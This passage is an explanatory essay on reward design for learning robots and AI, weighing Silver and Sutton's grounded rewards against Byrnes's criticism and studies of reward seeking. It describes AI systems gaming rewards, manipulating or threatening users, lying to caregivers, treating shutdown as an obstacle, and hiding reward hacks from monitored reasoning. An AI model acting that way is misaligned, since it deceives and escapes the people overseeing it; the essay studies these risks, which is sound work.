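The strongest reply to Turner is that a good learner doesn't keep its mistaken values for long. If it keeps learning throughout its life, the reward function scores each new thing it tries and corrects its estimate of that thing's value. People 100,000 years ago had no desire for ice cream, video games or fentanyl. Their descendants invented all three, and each strongly triggers rewards that the human brain already had. A capable robot would similarly keep finding things that its reward function scores highly, including things its designers never considered. This could cause trouble even if the robot didn't want reward itself.

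Turner's argument holds for actions the learner never tries and the reply holds for those it does, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. A robot infant is meant to try many things over many years, so its values should move towards what it is rewarded for. The exceptions are actions it deliberately avoids, such as taking the drug, and actions it can take only once.

Researchers have begun to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models seek reward. According to vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained each version on invented documents describing what its grader favored and what another authority, such as the user or the law, favored, to see whether versions with more reinforcement learning were more inclined to please the grader. When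 vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, the effect did not appear.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always turn a model into a reward seeker. This result is weaker evidence about robot infants, because a language model acquires most of its habits from human text before it receives any reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Turner's argument implies that designers need this information.

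### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Sutton has also proposed a way to choose the reward. He wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. They predict that future machines will learn mainly from what happens when they act, and less from human writing and ratings.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards in which a person judges an action before seeing its results. A machine trained on such judgements can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. TAMER had a similar limitation when it learned Tetris. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences. For example, the machine should bake a cake and find out whether the person who eats it likes the taste, rather than ask an expert to rate the recipe.

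The world is full of possible signals, including exam results, energy consumption, profit and pain. Any one of them could train a machine, but people want a machine that can pursue many different goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network compute the reward. It would take in the machine's interactions with the user and the world, and select or combine signals to suit what the user has asked for. If the user says "improve my fitness", the reward might be

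r = w₁ × (steps taken) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) − w₃ × (resting heart rate)

with the weights depending on the user. For someone who wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be their exam results.

The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to increase that satisfaction. This would be a second level of learning, above the one that maximises the current reward. A few reports from the user could guide a lot of independent practice. Unlike the video judges that Luo and colleagues used, this learned reward model would keep changing.

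None of the published accounts of the Beijing kindergarten indicates that its robots use this design, but it would suit them fairly well. A robot covered in sensors has many signals to combine, and a caregiver could supply the satisfaction reports.

### Byrnes's criticism

Byrnes agrees that machines of this kind are coming but thinks the proposal would make them dangerous. His first objection is that a sufficiently capable machine could raise its reward signals in unintended ways. It could increase someone's step count by forcing them to exercise, or by taking their step tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could increase their sleep by drugging them, and a machine rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

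Including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the machine could get higher satisfaction reports by threatening or manipulating the user. The same applies to signs of happiness or distress, since each new signal is another measurement the machine could influence directly.

Suppose the upper level can choose any weighting of 100 signals. Byrnes calls this set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that the choice doesn't help if every weighting would lead a very capable machine to do something terrible.

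Engineers fix bad rewards by trial and error. They train the machine, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a long time. It stops working when the machine can plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. Such a machine could behave well until its makers could no longer correct it, so the earlier successes would have given them false confidence.

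Friendly behaviour would not be reassuring either. In Byrnes's example, an observer watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream and learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want some. Most people also have social drives that make them inclined to do what those around them do, particularly people they admire. A machine without such drives could learn everything about what its users want and remain indifferent to them, and it would then be kind only as long as kindness got it something else it wanted.

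Byrnes thinks a reward function that avoids all this probably exists, though nobody has found it. He hopes something like Approval Reward could be part of it.

The argument is strongest about the reward function itself, because Silver and Sutton don't explain how their network would distinguish a satisfied user from a frightened one. The prediction that such a machine would be indifferent to people also depends on nearly all of its behaviour coming from reward. Some robots now use language models to decide what to try, as the RATs robot arm did during play, so part of their behaviour comes from what people have written. Byrnes himself considers today's language models more trustworthy for this reason.

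### The best defence

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when machines act on their own for long periods, but they argue that a reward which can change is safer than one which can't. If a paperclip-making machine started to alarm people, the network could alter the reward long before the machine had used up the Earth's resources. People often do this with each other, as when a manager changes a sales target that employees are gaming. Silver and Sutton add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

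They also expect the physical world to slow things down. A machine can't test a new drug overnight, however clever it is, because the trials take time. This would give people longer to notice a mistake.

A reader of Byrnes's essay improved on this defence by arguing that a young machine can't force anyone to praise it, and its clumsy early attempts would earn disapproval. By the time it was powerful enough to succeed, it would have learned not to try. Byrnes answered that a chess program learns early on that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still discovers that sacrificing the queen sometimes wins. Any learner good enough to run a company would likewise have to be able to revise its early lessons.

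Another reader argued that companies will be forced to solve specification gaming, because a machine that fakes its results is useless. Byrnes replied that an owner could press a reward button only after checking that the money had arrived in the bank, and that a machine rewarded this way could be very profitable without caring about its owner.

Recent experience gives the defence some support. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But Byrnes also expects repeated correction to reduce cheating in the short term, so the report doesn't settle the disagreement, which depends on whether people can finish correcting the reward before a machine can stop them.

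The defence seems adequate for a robot infant that weighs a few kilograms and often falls over, since its caregiver can pick it up and switch it off. The danger is that its designers would keep the same reward scheme for much more capable robots because it had worked for the infant.

### Punishing a lie and punishing a detected lie

Silver and Sutton's defence relies on the user noticing when something has gone wrong. This is a problem even for modest machines, and lying is the clearest example.

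A designer who wants to punish a robot for lying and one who wants to punish it for getting caught lying will write the same program, because a reward function can only respond to a lie that something detects. The program subtracts 1 when the detector goes off, and an undetected lie earns 0 under either plan. Two robots with the same experiences would therefore receive the same rewards and learn the same things.

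Suppose a robot that learns from reward has knocked over a cup, and its caregiver asks who did it. If it admits the accident, she frowns, and the frown lowers its reward by 0.2. If she catches it lying, its reward falls by 1.

| Answer | Chance of getting caught | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | | −0.2 |
| A clumsy lie | 90% | −0.9 |
| A careful lie | 5% | −0.05 |

The punishment teaches the robot to tell careful lies instead of clumsy ones. Doubling it would not help, since a careful lie would then reduce the robot's reward by 0.1 on average, still less than telling the truth would. The punishment would have to be greater than 4 before telling the truth earned more reward than lying, and greater than 20 if the robot found a lie that its caregiver caught only 1% of the time.

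Turner's argument gives some reason for hope. If all the robot's early lies are clumsy, it might come to value every kind of lie at −0.9 and never try a careful one, much as some people never try an addictive drug. Its honesty would then be a case of goal misgeneralisation that benefits the designer, because its values would have generalised beyond what the reward function scores.

A robot that keeps experimenting could easily lose such honesty. With a learning rate of 0.5, each careful lie that goes undetected halves the penalty the robot expects, from 0.9 to 0.45, then 0.225, then about 0.11. After three undetected lies, the robot expects to do better by lying than by telling the truth.

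### Punishing the thought

A designer might try to avoid the problem by examining the robot's reasoning as well as its actions. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when a model is about to cheat, the plan often appears there. Penalizing such reasoning might therefore seem to target the intention to cheat, even when the cheating itself would go unnoticed.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what can happen when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words to do with hacking the reward became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

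The model had learned to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them, though at the end it still mentioned nearly two thirds of them. A comparable run supports this explanation. In that run, the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

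It may be safer to leave the reasoning out of the reward. Training is then less likely to teach the model to hide things there, and people can still read the reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

The result is also a warning for Byrnes's own approach, because Approval Reward would respond to a reading of the machine's thoughts. A machine trained this way might become honest, or it might learn to think in ways that the reading doesn't detect.
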